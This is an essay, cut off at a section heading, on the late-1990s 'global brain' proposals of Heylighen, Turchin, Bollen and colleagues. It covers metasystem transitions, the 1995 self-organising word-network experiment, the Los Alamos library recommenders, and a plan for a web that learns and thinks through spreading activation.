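# The Global Brain: Proposals around 2000 for Superhuman Intelligence Emerging from the Internet

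## What the global brain meant and where the idea came from

The global brain is the idea that people and computers, once a single network connects them, will together form a mind more capable than any person. Versions of it are more than a century old. It became a technical proposal in the 1990s, when a small group of cyberneticists, AI researchers and futurists looked at the young World Wide Web and thought they could see how to turn it into something like a brain. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies.)

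Francis Heylighen, a Belgian physicist turned cyberneticist, defined the global brain in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000) as the intelligent network that all the people on the planet are forming with their computers and communication links. Like a brain, this network would solve problems, make decisions, learn and have new ideas. No person, organisation or computer would control it, because its thinking would happen in all its parts at once.

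That definition covers all of connected humanity. Heylighen also used the term for something much smaller, and much of the later argument about safety depends on the difference. In the narrow sense, the global brain is an intelligent web, made up of ordinary web pages and algorithms that learn from how people use them. Such a system only gives advice, which users can ignore. In the wide sense, it is the global community that interacts through the internet, which can adopt laws and standards that its members have to obey. Principia Cybernetica Web therefore concludes that the community can force people to do things but the web cannot. Heylighen also thought the global community was slowly becoming aware of itself. The web algorithms of 2000 could not monitor themselves, though he saw no obstacle in principle to giving them that ability.

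### The vocabulary

A superorganism is an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. Ant nests and beehives are the standard examples, since little that a single ant does makes sense apart from the colony's survival. If human society is also a superorganism, its communication network is the nervous system, hence the brain metaphor. However, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, Heylighen wrote that humans are still much more independent than ants or cells, and compared society to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live either alone or together. He also left open whether tighter integration would produce one human "super-being" or just many enhanced individuals.

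Emergence means that a whole has properties that none of its parts has alone. The most important emergent property for the global brain is collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems that its members could not solve separately. Ant colonies can do this even though each ant has little intelligence. Heylighen held that members who are already intelligent can also gain from collective intelligence, provided they differ from one another, because a crowd in which everybody makes the same choice is no smarter than one person.

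Hypertext means documents with links that a reader can follow to other documents, as on the web. A link connects two pages because one is relevant to the other, wherever the computers are, and Heylighen thought this resembled the way a brain connects concepts by association. But ordinary web links were fixed, so they provided only a memory. A brain also strengthens the associations it uses and lets the others fade, and in 1994 Heylighen and his colleagues in Brussels began to experiment with links that did the same.

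Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the name Singularity for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) called the creation of such intelligence imminent and listed several ways it might happen, including computers that are "awake". Heylighen thought that, just as an AI able to create a still more intelligent one might trigger Vinge's Singularity, a global brain that became intelligent enough to improve its own thinking would set off much the same process.

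### Three lines of descent

*Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) sorts the idea's forerunners into organicists, encyclopedists and emergentists. Heylighen was himself a participant and wanted to present his own theory as the synthesis of all three, but the scheme works well enough as a guide to the idea's history.

The organicists saw society as a living thing. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer developed this idea at length in *Principles of Sociology* (1876–96), arguing that a society, like an animal, becomes more complex as it grows, and its parts come to depend more on one another. But Spencer did not describe society as having a brain. In the higher animals, consciousness is confined to one small part of the body, while in a society it is spread throughout the whole, which Spencer called a cardinal difference. Heylighen attributed the missing brain to Spencer's having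 no concept of a global information network. That explanation seems a little hasty, because Heylighen's own global brain also has no central organ and so still differs from an animal in the way Spencer described.

Organicism also has an awkward political record. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed the plebeians by arguing that the hands should not rebel against the other organs. Critics on both the left and the right have since seen the metaphor as an excuse for keeping people in their place.

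The encyclopedists wanted to collect everything humanity knows and make it available to everyone. In 1935 Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of documentation (now information science), imagined machinery that would register events as they happened, so that anyone could read about them on a screen from an armchair. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia under constant revision, which he expected to lead to world peace. Neither had a clear idea of the technology, and they speculated about filing systems, microfilm and the telephone. The American engineer Vannevar Bush described linked documents in 1945, for a device that would extend one person's memory. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", planned a worldwide version that never got beyond rudimentary prototypes. Tim Berners-Lee's web of 1991 succeeded with a simple document format and a universal scheme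 of addresses, which let a page on one computer link directly to a page on any other. This work contributed the idea of a shared memory to the global brain, but much less about how such a brain would think. Heylighen judged that even Wikipedia comes close to the world memory of Otlet and Wells but remains far from an active, autonomous brain.

The emergentists focused on thinking, or at least on consciousness. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, held that evolution increases complexity, which in turn increases consciousness. He thought the biosphere would be followed by the noosphere, a worldwide network of thought and communication in which humanity would reach a spiritual union. The Vatican suppressed these views, and Teilhard's major works came out only after his death in 1955. Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions,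 updated Teilhard's ideas in a 1982 book, coined the term "global brain", and recommended meditation as a way for people worldwide to achieve deeper synergy. In the 1990s the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress connected these ideas to the internet. He argued that a brain has about 10 billion neurons and the Earth would soon have nearly 10 billion people, so one might expect a jump to a new level of organisation if people could communicate fast enough.

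Heylighen objected to this argument because the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons, so the coincidence disappears, and because the analogy was only a coarse one. His more basic complaint was that the emergentists never explained how or why a new level would arise.

### Turchin's metasystem transitions

The group took its explanation from Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist. His book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), whose title echoes Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, described the whole history of life as a series of metasystem transitions. In each transition, separate systems come under a new, higher level of control.

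Turchin and the systems theorist Cliff Joslyn later defined the metasystem transition more formally in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*. In their definition, a new system S′ unites some number of copies of a system S, possibly with variations, and also contains a mechanism for controlling the copies' behaviour and production. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S, and its creation is a metasystem transition.

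The classic example is the step from single cells to multicellular life. Here S is a cell that can survive on its own. It reproduces, and the copies stay together. At first the control mechanism is little more than whatever holds the cells in one clump. In later transitions, cells specialise, tissues and organs form, and hormones and nerves come to regulate the whole body.

Each transition also creates a new kind of activity. If A is what the top level of a system does, the new level does A′, and Turchin and Joslyn wrote the relation as

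control of A = A′

Applied repeatedly, this gives a series of levels. Control of position is movement, and control of movement is the simple reflex. Next come complex reflexes, then association, the ability to learn conditioned responses. Control of association is human thinking, and control of human thinking is culture.

The concept of a metasystem transition is very broad. Turchin and Joslyn counted both the formation of an army from conscripts and the introduction of the Fortran programming language. Even a single system with no copies qualifies if a new level of control appears above it. This makes the theory easy to apply to the past, but Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory* also proposed to apply it to the future, by reconstructing history since the Big Bang as a sequence of such transitions and then extrapolating. It's not obvious that this extrapolation is legitimate.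 Turchin accepted that evolution works by trial and error and has no goals, and on that view past transitions don't guarantee another one.

The theory also did not settle what the next level of control would be. In the book's last chapter, Turchin said it was science, whose models of reality form the "super-brain" of humanity as a whole, which he saw as a super-being. In their Cybernetic Manifesto, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin and Joslyn foresaw people merging into "human super-beings" through direct connections between their nervous systems. By 2000, Heylighen was proposing the computer network as the next level.

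A harder problem, from evolutionary biology, is that any cooperative group attracts free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing. For this reason biologists regard transitions of this kind as rare, though they agree that some have happened. According to Heylighen, no other global brain researcher had dealt with this problem. In 1995 he and the social scientist Donald Campbell worked out a preliminary answer based on conformity. In a group whose members communicate closely, the majority tends to impose its beliefs and morals on the minority, and a free rider is usually a minority of one. Groups whose rules favour cooperation then outcompete the others, and cooperating groups get larger as communication spreads. This may well be right about free riders, but it is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's claim that the global brain would owe its intelligence to the diversity of its members.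 People would have to keep disagreeing in their opinions while conforming in their conduct, and the mechanism he described pushes them to conform in both.

Turchin had seen a political version of the same danger. He warned in the book that his comparison of society with a multicellular organism could, in vulgarised form, easily lead to the idea of a fascist-type totalitarian state, but he added that this was no reason to think the theory false. He had reason to take the danger seriously because he had lost his job in 1974 after publicly defending the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, and a Soviet publisher that had accepted the book never published it.

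### The people

Turchin had to emigrate to the United States in 1977. Ten years later he came into contact with Joslyn, who was also a software engineer, and told him of a plan for a complete philosophical system that many authors would write together. Joslyn suggested using hypertext and electronic mail to do this. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*, the two founded the Principia Cybernetica Project and began publicising it on a cybernetics mailing list in autumn 1989. The name alludes to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead applied mathematical methods to the foundations of mathematics. Turchin and Joslyn hoped to do something similar for cybernetics.

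They had written the Manifesto in a strong tone to provoke a reaction, and it started a sometimes heated debate on the list. Heylighen replied with detailed comments and joined the editorial board in the spring of 1990. In July 1993 the project set up a web server at the Free University of Brussels, the first in Belgium, and in January 1994 took on a full-time research assistant, Johan Bollen.

The editors expected different things from the network. Goertzel (2000), in *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, described Turchin as wanting researchers to refine formal concepts step by step and doubting that averaging everyone's opinions would ever produce deep understanding. Heylighen and Joslyn, who were younger, had more hope for mass participation.

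Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician, was by then designing algorithms for an intelligent computer system on a global scale. He and Heylighen made contact in 1996, and a study group on the global brain began work that August. Principia Cybernetica Web's *PCP-news digest 1996-98* lists nine members, all of whom had researched the subject and published on it: Russell, Mayer-Kress, Turchin, Heylighen, Bollen, Goertzel, the futurologist Joël de Rosnay, the biologist Gregory Stock, and Lee Chen, who modelled the internet as an organism. Nine busy people were too few to keep a discussion going, so in 1997 they opened the mailing list to outsiders, with a selection procedure to keep out "mudheads and crackpots".

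Accounts differ on who founded this Global Brain Group. Goertzel's profile of his colleague, *Francis Heylighen*, names Heylighen alone. Heylighen named both himself and Goertzel in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Organizations Associated with Principia Cybernetica* (1999), in the FAQ a year later and in his 2011 history. Heylighen's version is probably the better one, since he shares the credit in it, and it fits with his having served as chair.

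The members shared a metaphor but disagreed about much else. Some thought the mind would arise on its own once enough people communicated fast enough, which is roughly what Mayer-Kress's argument from numbers implies. Heylighen, Bollen and Goertzel thought somebody would have to engineer it, because a network that only stores and transmits data doesn't think. Heylighen did expect some kind of global integration whether or not anyone wanted it, since those who joined the network would have such an advantage over those who stayed out. Outside the group, the advocates of seed AI, a designed program that improves its own code until it becomes superintelligent, relied entirely on engineering and didn't need a worldwide network of minds.

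Heylighen thought the global brain would pursue humanity's goals, serving what people collectively want much as a market serves demand. Goertzel was less sure. He asked how much control the emerging system would have, and whether it would be "a weird new kind of social institution" or something that invades people's minds and turns them into a new kind of being.

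## The 1995 experiment in which a web of words reorganised itself

Bollen and Heylighen planned a web that thinks, and began with a small test of links that strengthen with use. Their March 1994 proposal, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Adaptive hypertext network*, had three stages: a test network of 100 to 200 English nouns, a network of real text pages, and finally the project's own website.

Bollen and Heylighen ran the first stage twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time and about three months apart. As they reported in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (1996), the pages were the 150 most frequent nouns in the LOB corpus, a standard collection of English texts. Frequent words are widely understood, and taking them from a list kept the experimenters' own preferences out of the choice. But many obvious associations could never form because the words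 were missing. "Cat" and "mouse", for example, were not frequent enough to be included.

Each word had a possible link to each of the other 149, each with a weight that started at a tiny random value. A program on a single Macintosh stored the weights. For each word it produced a web page with that word at the top and its ten strongest links below, in order of weight. At first, these lists were nonsense. The page for "mind" linked to table, order, figure, party, question, school, act, history, fact and wife.

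Volunteers came from newsgroups and mailing lists. The program started each one at a random word, showed a list of ten others, and asked which was most closely associated with it. Clicking on a word opened its page, with its own list of ten, and visitors continued until they got bored. Anyone who disliked all ten could ask for ten more. The instructions for a public version in 1996, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment*, warned against "exotic or hyper-personal" choices, such as going from "dog" to "socks" because of a father who hated dogs and wore red socks. Participants did not know that the program ranked the links. Bollen wrote in *Adaptive Hypertext Networks That Learn The Common Semantics Of Their Users* that this was to avoid feedback effects.

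The 1996 paper gives over 600 participants for each run, but this figure is an estimate. Bollen and Heylighen explained in *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* (1998) that they based it on about 12,000 requests to the server, assuming roughly ten requests per visit and one visit for most people. The first run received only 4,600 requests, which would mean about 460 people by the same method. This matters little for the results, since the network learned from clicks regardless of who clicked.

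### The three rules

The rules for changing the weights imitate Hebb's rule, the neuroscience principle that the connection between two brain cells gets stronger when they are active at nearly the same time. Here, visiting a page counts as activity.

- Frequency: when a user goes from A to B, the link A → B gains 1.
- Transitivity: when a user goes from A to B and then to C, the link A → C gains 0.5.
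- Symmetry: when a user goes from A to B, the reverse link B → A gains 0.3.

The first run used only frequency and transitivity, and the second used all three. Bollen and Heylighen called the two smaller values largely arbitrary, but they wanted to give more weight to links that somebody had chosen than to links that the program had guessed. The 1994 proposal had also included rules to delete weak links and to add random ones occasionally, but the experiment used neither. Links therefore never lost weight, and could fall in the list only when others overtook them.

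Suppose that a visitor starts at "knowledge" (A), clicks on "theory" (B) and then on "research" (C). The weights change as follows:

| Link | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| knowledge → theory (A → B) | +1 | +1 |
| theory → research (B → C) | +1 | +1 |
| knowledge → research (A → C) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| theory → knowledge (B → A) | no change | +0.3 |
| research → theory (C → B) | no change | +0.3 |

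This visit may well have added "research" to the ten words on the "knowledge" page, if it was not already there. *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, by Bollen and Heylighen, gives the starting weights as below 0.01, so a reward of 0.5 lifts a link above every link that has not yet been rewarded. If this visitor was the first to leave "knowledge", then "theory" moves to the top of the list, "research" comes second, and the word that was tenth drops off. New links take longer to appear later in a run. Once the tenth link has a weight of 3, about seven people have to go from "knowledge" to "research" through other words before the direct link appears.

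From then on, the new link gains 1 and climbs each time a visitor clicks on it, but other links push it out again if visitors ignore it. Bollen and Heylighen thought of this as evolution, with transitivity and symmetry producing variation and frequency providing selection.

Something like this happened to "research" in the second run. Heylighen's *Mining Associative Meanings from the Web* (2001) lists the ten strongest links from "knowledge" as the run progressed. "Research" is absent after 200 clicks, fifth after 800 and third after 4,000. The 1998 paper reports that transitivity or symmetry introduced this link before visitors took it up. The same was true of at least six of the twenty strongest links in the network. The number may be higher, because the program saved the weights only once every 200 clicks, too rarely to show which rule had acted first in the other cases.

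### How fast it settled, and on what

Most words in both networks had sensible links after about 2,500 clicks, which is only about 17 clicks per word, or the work of some 250 people. After 600 clicks, the list for "mind" began with thought, idea and research, but it also included "light" and "law". After 4,200 clicks, the list was thought, idea, knowledge, view, education, theory, development, research, change and problem.

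After that, not much changed. As Bollen and Heylighen pointed out, this was partly because the rewards stayed the same size while the totals kept growing, so a click that could send a link to the top of the list on the first day made almost no difference a few weeks later. The slowdown therefore doesn't prove that the network had found the right answer.

They also worried about a rich-get-richer effect. People tend to pick from the top of a list, and only about one in four asked for a second list of ten. A link that happened to start near the top would get more clicks, which would keep it there. If this effect were strong, two runs with different random starting weights should have produced quite different networks.

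The clusters of related words in the two networks overlapped by 76%, though Bollen and Heylighen did not regard this as conclusive. In 1998 they also reported a correlation of 0.58 between the two networks' link weights. "Reliable" seems to me too strong a word for this, since one network's weights account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Some of the difference must come from the symmetry rule, which only the second network had.

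A more serious problem was what they called the attractor effect. Words with many incoming links drew more visitors, which strengthened those links further, until almost every path in the first run ended in the same group of abstract words. Words outside the group got few visitors, so their links improved little. Symmetry helped, because every strong link into the group now produced a weaker link out of it. Heylighen later wrote that all 150 words had developed strong connections to the words most related to them, but the 1996 paper reports a much weaker result for the words with few visitors.

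It is also unclear how much symmetry sped up the reorganisation. Heylighen wrote that the second run needed about half the time to reach a similar quality, but the 1998 measurements of how quickly the weights changed show that run only slightly ahead in the early phase.

### The clusters

Bollen and Heylighen then looked for groups of words with strong links to one another in the second network. They found nine, and gave them names:

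| Name | Examples | Number of words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | century, day, week | 9 |
| Space | place, area, point | 4 |
| Movement | action, road, car | 5 |
| Control | authority, power, influence | 4 |
| Cognition | idea, theory, language | 29 |
| Intimacy | love, mother, bed | 20 |
| Vitality | boy, man, health | 4 |
| Society | state, town, commonwealth | 4 |
| Office | building, work, room | 4 |

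This is a good result for rules that use only two or three words at a time. Nobody programmed in the fact that "century" and "week" have something in common. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cluster Analysis of Word Associations* suggests that at least the first five clusters correspond to fundamental philosophical categories, and that an experiment like this could discover such categories automatically.

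The nine clusters contain only 83 of the 150 words. "Morning" and "night" were in the network but are missing from Time, and "money", "market", "trade" and "tax" are in no cluster. Bollen and Heylighen thought nearly all the words were in the right class and named "side", in Cognition, as a rare exception. But "boy" and "man" are in Vitality with "health", while "girl" and "woman" are in Intimacy with "bed" and "wife". The network reflected its visitors' associations, including their stereotypes.

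### Did it match what people think?

In 1995 Bollen admitted that nobody yet knew whether the stable network represented anything real. Heylighen tried to test it against word association norms, which psychologists collect by saying a word to many people and noting the first word each person thinks of. But the published norms and the 150 nouns had too few pairs in common. The correlations were positive where he could calculate them, but he said that this could hardly count as a reliable validation.

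Bollen therefore ran a smaller study with the 40 most frequent nouns in Dutch. Flemish psychology students saw all 40 on a screen and drew lines between the words they considered related. The strength of each association was the share of students who drew that line, so a line drawn by 10 students out of 30 would count as 0.33. Bollen compared the students' map with a network that had learned from clicks. Heylighen reported that the two were strongly correlated but did not give the figure. This is the best evidence that the method measures human associations, because the students' map did not come from the learning rules.

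The 1998 paper reports a quantitative validation, but it tests something narrower. Bollen and Heylighen wrote a program that browsed in place of people. They gave it a fixed map of associations and a target word, and on each page it chose the link whose word had the strongest association with the target. It trained 20 networks from scratch, with 3,000 clicks each. On average, the trained networks had a correlation of 0.79 with one another, which they took as a measure of reliability, and 0.82 with the program's map, which they took as a measure of validity.

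The map came from the networks of the 1995 runs. Bollen and Heylighen conceded that this looked circular, but replied that any map with enough structure would have worked, because the question was only whether the networks would reproduce it. I think they were right. The simulation shows that the rules can recover a map from the clicks of a browser that follows it consistently, but not that the map described human associations well. The simulated browser also chose by association alone, regardless of a link's position in the list. The test therefore left out the human habit of picking from the top, which was the main reason to doubt the networks.

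### From 150 words to the web

The experiment supports the limited claim that simple local rules and a few hundred people can produce a useful order that none of them planned. It did not test problem-solving, though Bollen and Heylighen came close with a guessing game they played with the finished network. The game used spreading activation, a search method in which interest in one item passes along weighted links to related items. In Bollen and Heylighen's *Finding words through spreading activation* (1998), the clues "control" and "society" led to "government", and "work", "room" and "building" led to "office". Heylighen judged in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that the network played about as well as a person, within the limits of its 150 words, but he gave no scores. Even in this game, a person has to supply the question, and the network has no goal of its own.

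The experiment also provided little evidence of how the method would work on the web. A visitor who disliked the first ten words could in principle go through all 149, which is impossible with millions of pages. A noun also has no content beyond itself, whereas a link with a promising title can lead to a useless page and still be rewarded for the click. Bollen and Heylighen suggested rewarding a link only if the user stayed on the page for a while or went on from there. Heylighen later proposed that visits of up to about five seconds should receive no reward. The reward would then rise with reading time and level off after a few minutes, since the reader might have left the computer.

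Another objection was that links based on popularity would favour the lowest common denominator. Bollen and Heylighen answered that a page author's own links would stay in place, and that the readers of a specialised page are mostly specialists, who will add links the author didn't know about. Their answer is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because a network of common nouns has no specialised pages.

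They treated a technical obstacle as the most basic. In the experiment, one program held all the weights and recorded every click. On the web, the pages are on many separate servers with no central control. When a user goes from B to C, the browser sends C's server the address of B. This is enough for the symmetry rule, because C's server can strengthen its own link back to B. But if the user had come to B from A, transitivity requires a stronger link from A to C, and that link is on A's server. C's server receives no information about A, and A's server receives none about the user's visit to C.

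The researchers proposed changing HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to communicate. Each request would also carry the address of the page before last, and C's server would send a message to A's server, which could then strengthen the link from A to C. Frequency has a similar problem when a link leads to another server, because the destination server receives the click. The 1998 paper therefore calls for a protocol that lets servers exchange information about which links to strengthen. Web pages would also have to change, because authors write links into the text. The researchers pointed to Hyper-G, an enhanced version of the web that stored links separately, so that a server could add a list of learned links at the bottom of a page.

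The alternative to a shared protocol is one central database, as in the experiment. This is much easier to build, because nobody else has to agree to it. But whoever runs the database can see which links everyone follows and decide how to rank them, which is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's definition of the global brain as a network that no person or organisation controls.

### The library at Los Alamos

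Bollen then took the method to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where he worked with a group that included Joslyn and the complex systems researcher Luis Rocha. The laboratory's research library gave its scientists access to millions of articles, and the library's servers already logged their requests. In *Biologically Motivated Distributed Designs for Adaptive Knowledge Management*, Rocha and Bollen (2001) described two recommendation systems they were building for the library. They could not alter the commercial databases that held the articles, so they set up their own repository of records pointing to those articles.

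One system, TalkMine, worked on keywords. If users kept combining two keywords in their searches, it brought them closer together, and it could even add a keyword to a database that had no documents on the subject. The other system, @ApWeb, developed directly from the 1995 experiment. The experiment's lists had changed while people were using them, but @ApWeb left the existing links unchanged, worked out from the logs which documents people read one after another, and only then used the result for recommendations. This should weaken the rich-get-richer effect, because early clicks no longer change what later users see while the system collects data.

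Rocha and Bollen applied @ApWeb to users' paths through the 423 pages of the Principia Cybernetica website. In the work they described, this was the closest the project came to the third stage of the 1994 plan. They also applied it to about 800 academic journals and used spreading activation to search the result. Given *Journal of Theoretical Biology* and *Artificial Intelligence*, the system recommended journals including *Statistics and Probability Letters*, *Cellular Immunology* and *Naturwissenschaften*. Rocha and Bollen were pleased that it had found related journals with no words in common with the query. It's hard to tell from the list how good these recommendations were.

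Bollen and Luce (2002), in *Evaluation of Digital Library Impact and User Communities*, gave more detail about a version they ran on the library's 1998 logs, which contained 31,992 requests by 1,842 users for articles in 472 journals. Whenever one user requested two articles in a row within a set time (an hour, in their worked example), the link between the two journals grew slightly stronger. The resulting network had recognisable clusters, such as biochemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics.

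It also reflected who was using the library. *Synthetic Metals* ranked third among journals by use, ahead of *Science*, whose impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) was more than twenty times as high. Across all 472 journals, the correlation between local use and impact factor was only 0.26. Reflecting local use helps a librarian decide what to buy, but it raises the question of whose associations a global brain would learn, since physicists at a weapons laboratory would train it very differently from readers at a public library.

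Bollen and Luce called the prototype recommendation services quite successful but gave no measurements. Rocha (2001), in *Adaptive Webs for Heterarchies with Diverse Communities of Users*, wrote that systems that learn from a whole community have a privacy advantage because they can work without a profile of each user. He also listed positive feedback as a disadvantage. Keeping the links fixed while the system learns only postpones that problem, because once people follow its recommendations, their clicks go into the next set of logs.

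## Heylighen and Bollen's plan for a web that thinks

The noun experiment and the library systems dealt only with learning. In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) set out the rest of the plan, which had four levels: fixed links, learning, thinking and the discovery of new concepts. At the time, they called the global brain the "super-brain".

Heylighen and Bollen took the order of the levels from Turchin's series of metasystem transitions, which runs from simple reflexes to complex reflexes, learning and thinking. A rudimentary brain appears with complex reflexes, when nerve pathways cross and interact according to a fixed programme. They saw a similar history in communication. The telephone connected one person to another, broadcasting reached many people at once, and the internet connected many to many, with computers at the nodes that could process what they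 received. They thought the network of 1996 had reached the stage of the rudimentary brain and was about to move to the next level.

### From fixed links to learning

With fixed links, the web works only as a memory, and people have to choose every link themselves. Heylighen and Bollen argued that because nobody can get an overview of millions of documents, linking by hand had produced a labyrinth.

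The learning level applies the method of the 1995 experiment to the whole web. Its rules only need information about pages at most two steps apart, but they can eventually link pages that are much further apart. If enough people follow a long path from A to Z, shortcuts gradually replace the steps in between until A links straight to Z. Principia Cybernetica's *Learning Webs* compares these shortcuts to macros, single commands that replace a common series of actions. A new document's links would start to adapt as soon as people read it.

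### Thinking as spreading activation

Keyword search can miss relevant pages and return irrelevant ones. A search for "pet" and "disease" misses a page that uses "animal" and "illness" instead, and it may return pages about PET scans. Heylighen and Bollen proposed to solve this with spreading activation, which can find a relevant page even if it contains none of the user's words.

Each page first receives an activation in proportion to its estimated relevance to the query. The activation then flows along the links:

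aⱼ′ = Σᵢ aᵢ × wᵢⱼ, counting only pages i with aᵢ ≥ θ

Here aᵢ is the activation of page i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from i to j, and aⱼ′ is the new activation of page j. A page whose activation is below the threshold θ passes nothing on. The step repeats until a satisfactory answer turns up or the activation dies away.

Heylighen and Bollen gave the example of a dog that regularly licks the mirror at home. The owner wonders whether this is a symptom of a disease and searches for "dog", "licking" and "mirror". If the literature on dog diseases described a mirror-licking syndrome, an ordinary search would find it. But the dog may be one case of a more general phenomenon, that certain animals like to touch glass, and the page that explains this may mention neither dogs nor mirrors. Activation would spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching",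 and would bring up pages that contain all three of these broader concepts.

They gave no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative. The three query words start with an activation of 1 each, the threshold is 0.2, and the weights of each page's outgoing links add up to at most 1.

| Page | Calculation | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal (from "dog") | 1 × 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Glass (from "mirror") | 1 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
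| Touching (from "licking") | 1 × 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Telescopes (from "mirror") | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Why animals touch glass (from "animal", "glass" and "touching") | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Animal grooming (from "animal") | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Window cleaning (from "glass") | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |

The page on why animals touch glass ranks first because it receives activation from three sources, even though every link into it is weaker than the links to grooming and window cleaning. "Telescopes" is below the threshold, so the search doesn't continue into astronomy.

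The result depends heavily on the weights, so a web that had learned poor associations would give poor results. If the link from "licking" to "touching" had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.4, "touching" would also fall below the threshold. The right page would then score 0.33 and rank below the page on animal grooming.

Heylighen and Bollen wanted to add some labelled links, with meanings such as "is a" or "has part". The web could then answer, for example, a request for all diseases that attack non-carnivorous pet mammals. They also wanted to keep the unlabelled associations, because a fixed set of labels would limit what the network could express.

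The search can be called thinking in Turchin's sense, which is combining concepts that had no association beforehand, because it brings the dog and the glass together without a direct link between them. But it returns a page that somebody has already written. The promised answer to "practically any question for which an answer somewhere exists" is extremely good retrieval. The owner still has to read the page and realise that it explains the dog.

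Apart from the word-guessing game, the evidence for this level was a small simulation. Heylighen described a program that searched the 150-noun network for a target word, choosing links the same way as the simulated browser in the 1998 paper. He wrote that it reached the target very quickly in most cases, but he gave no figures. This problem is easier than the dog owner's because the program was given the word to find.

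### Agents that copy themselves

Search engines and spreading activation normally ran on a single computer with an index of documents. To cover the whole web, Heylighen and Bollen turned to software agents, small programs that would travel between computers and make decisions for their users. They compared an agent to a bat's call, which goes out in all directions and comes back from whatever it hits. An agent could likewise explore pages without knowing in advance where the answer was, and report only the good ones.

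An agent would carry a list of keywords, possibly with weights, and score each page against it. Where several links looked promising, the agent would split into copies and divide its activation among them according to the strength of the links and the score of the page. If several copies arrived at the same page, their activations would add up. The agents would apply the formula without a central computer.

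Programs that copy themselves can also spread like a virus. The threshold prevents this, because an agent with too little activation cannot make further copies. Heylighen and Bollen also proposed limiting an agent's initial activation, perhaps in proportion to the computing resources its user was willing to use. In the dog example, total activation never exceeds 3, so at most 15 copies can have the 0.2 they need to keep copying.

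Agents would also learn. An agent that found the word "pet" in many of its user's documents could add it to the search. It could also report related pages to the web, which would strengthen the links between them for the next agent. This would make both good and bad searches easier to repeat. One agent's mistake could directly guide another, whereas links in the noun experiment gained strength only from the paths that people chose.

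### Discovering new concepts

Heylighen and Bollen called the highest level metarationality, the ability to create new concepts, rules and models automatically and so change one's own way of thinking. They expected the web's thinking to differ in kind from a person's only once it reached this level.

The method was data mining. If most of the documented dogs that lick mirrors also had a particular nervous disease, the web could infer that mirror-licking is a symptom, even if nobody had known this or entered it as a rule. Such an inference can easily go wrong, since people are more likely to document a dog's odd habits if the dog is ill. To test it, the web would need records of healthy dogs that lick mirrors, and few people write about those.

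Heylighen and Bollen listed several techniques for finding general rules in data, including statistical analysis and genetic algorithms, which produce many variants of a solution and keep the best. They admitted that these techniques were not yet integrated. They wanted a "metamodel", a model of how new models arise, and suggested starting by analysing the building blocks of knowledge, the ways to recombine them, and the criteria that separate good knowledge from bad. This was a research programme and not yet a mechanism, which is a significant weakness because this level was supposed to take the web beyond human thought.

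### Why people would take part

The plan also included a less automatic way to create knowledge, by asking people. The web would check its contents for gaps and contradictions, find the person most likely to understand the problem (perhaps the author or a regular reader of a relevant page), and ask them about it. Experts know many things they have never written down, and a clear question is often enough to bring them out. Principia Cybernetica's *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain*, an early version of the plan from January 1995, treats this questioning as part of the highest level. The questioning is easier to believe in than the data mining, because a person does the hardest step.

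Users' brains would in a sense become nodes of the network. A thought might run from one user to the web, then to another user and back to the web. Heylighen and Bollen realised that people might not want such close ties to a system they only partly controlled, and might refuse to answer its questions. They relied on reciprocity to overcome this reluctance. People stop answering your requests if you never answer theirs, so the web might serve only those who gave some knowledge in return.

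They expected a knowledge market to have this effect without a formal rule. Businesses would publish useful pages to attract customers, and academics would publish because their careers depended on it. Knowledge also keeps its value when people share it, unlike material goods. Authors and inventors have reason to restrict access to their work, but Heylighen and Bollen thought that tiny payments from very many users could reward them while making the knowledge practically free. They were more cautious about whether people's conflicting goals could merge into a common good and declined to make predictions.

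The reciprocity rule turned out to be unnecessary. Wikipedia lets everyone read without writing anything, and most readers never write. Search engines and online shops learn from what people click on and buy, so users contribute whether or not they mean to.

Heylighen and Bollen also wanted a much faster connection between person and web than a keyboard. In experiments at the time, people moved images on a screen by thinking "up" or "left". Sensors picked up their brain waves and software learned to interpret them, while the users learned to focus their thoughts so the software could read them more easily. Other researchers were developing chips to connect to nerves. Heylighen and Bollen imagined that a thought would start in someone's brain, continue on the web as an agent, and come back enriched. With a good enough interface, there would be no real border between internal and external thinking.

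Principia Cybernetica's *Direct Interfaces into the Global Brain* (1997) added more modest equipment: a computer on the belt, glasses that project information onto the wearer's surroundings, a microphone, and a trackball in the pocket. In 2000, Principia Cybernetica Web listed the direct brain connection as the only proposed technology that did not yet exist even as a prototype or in limited applications.

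### The knowledge bottleneck

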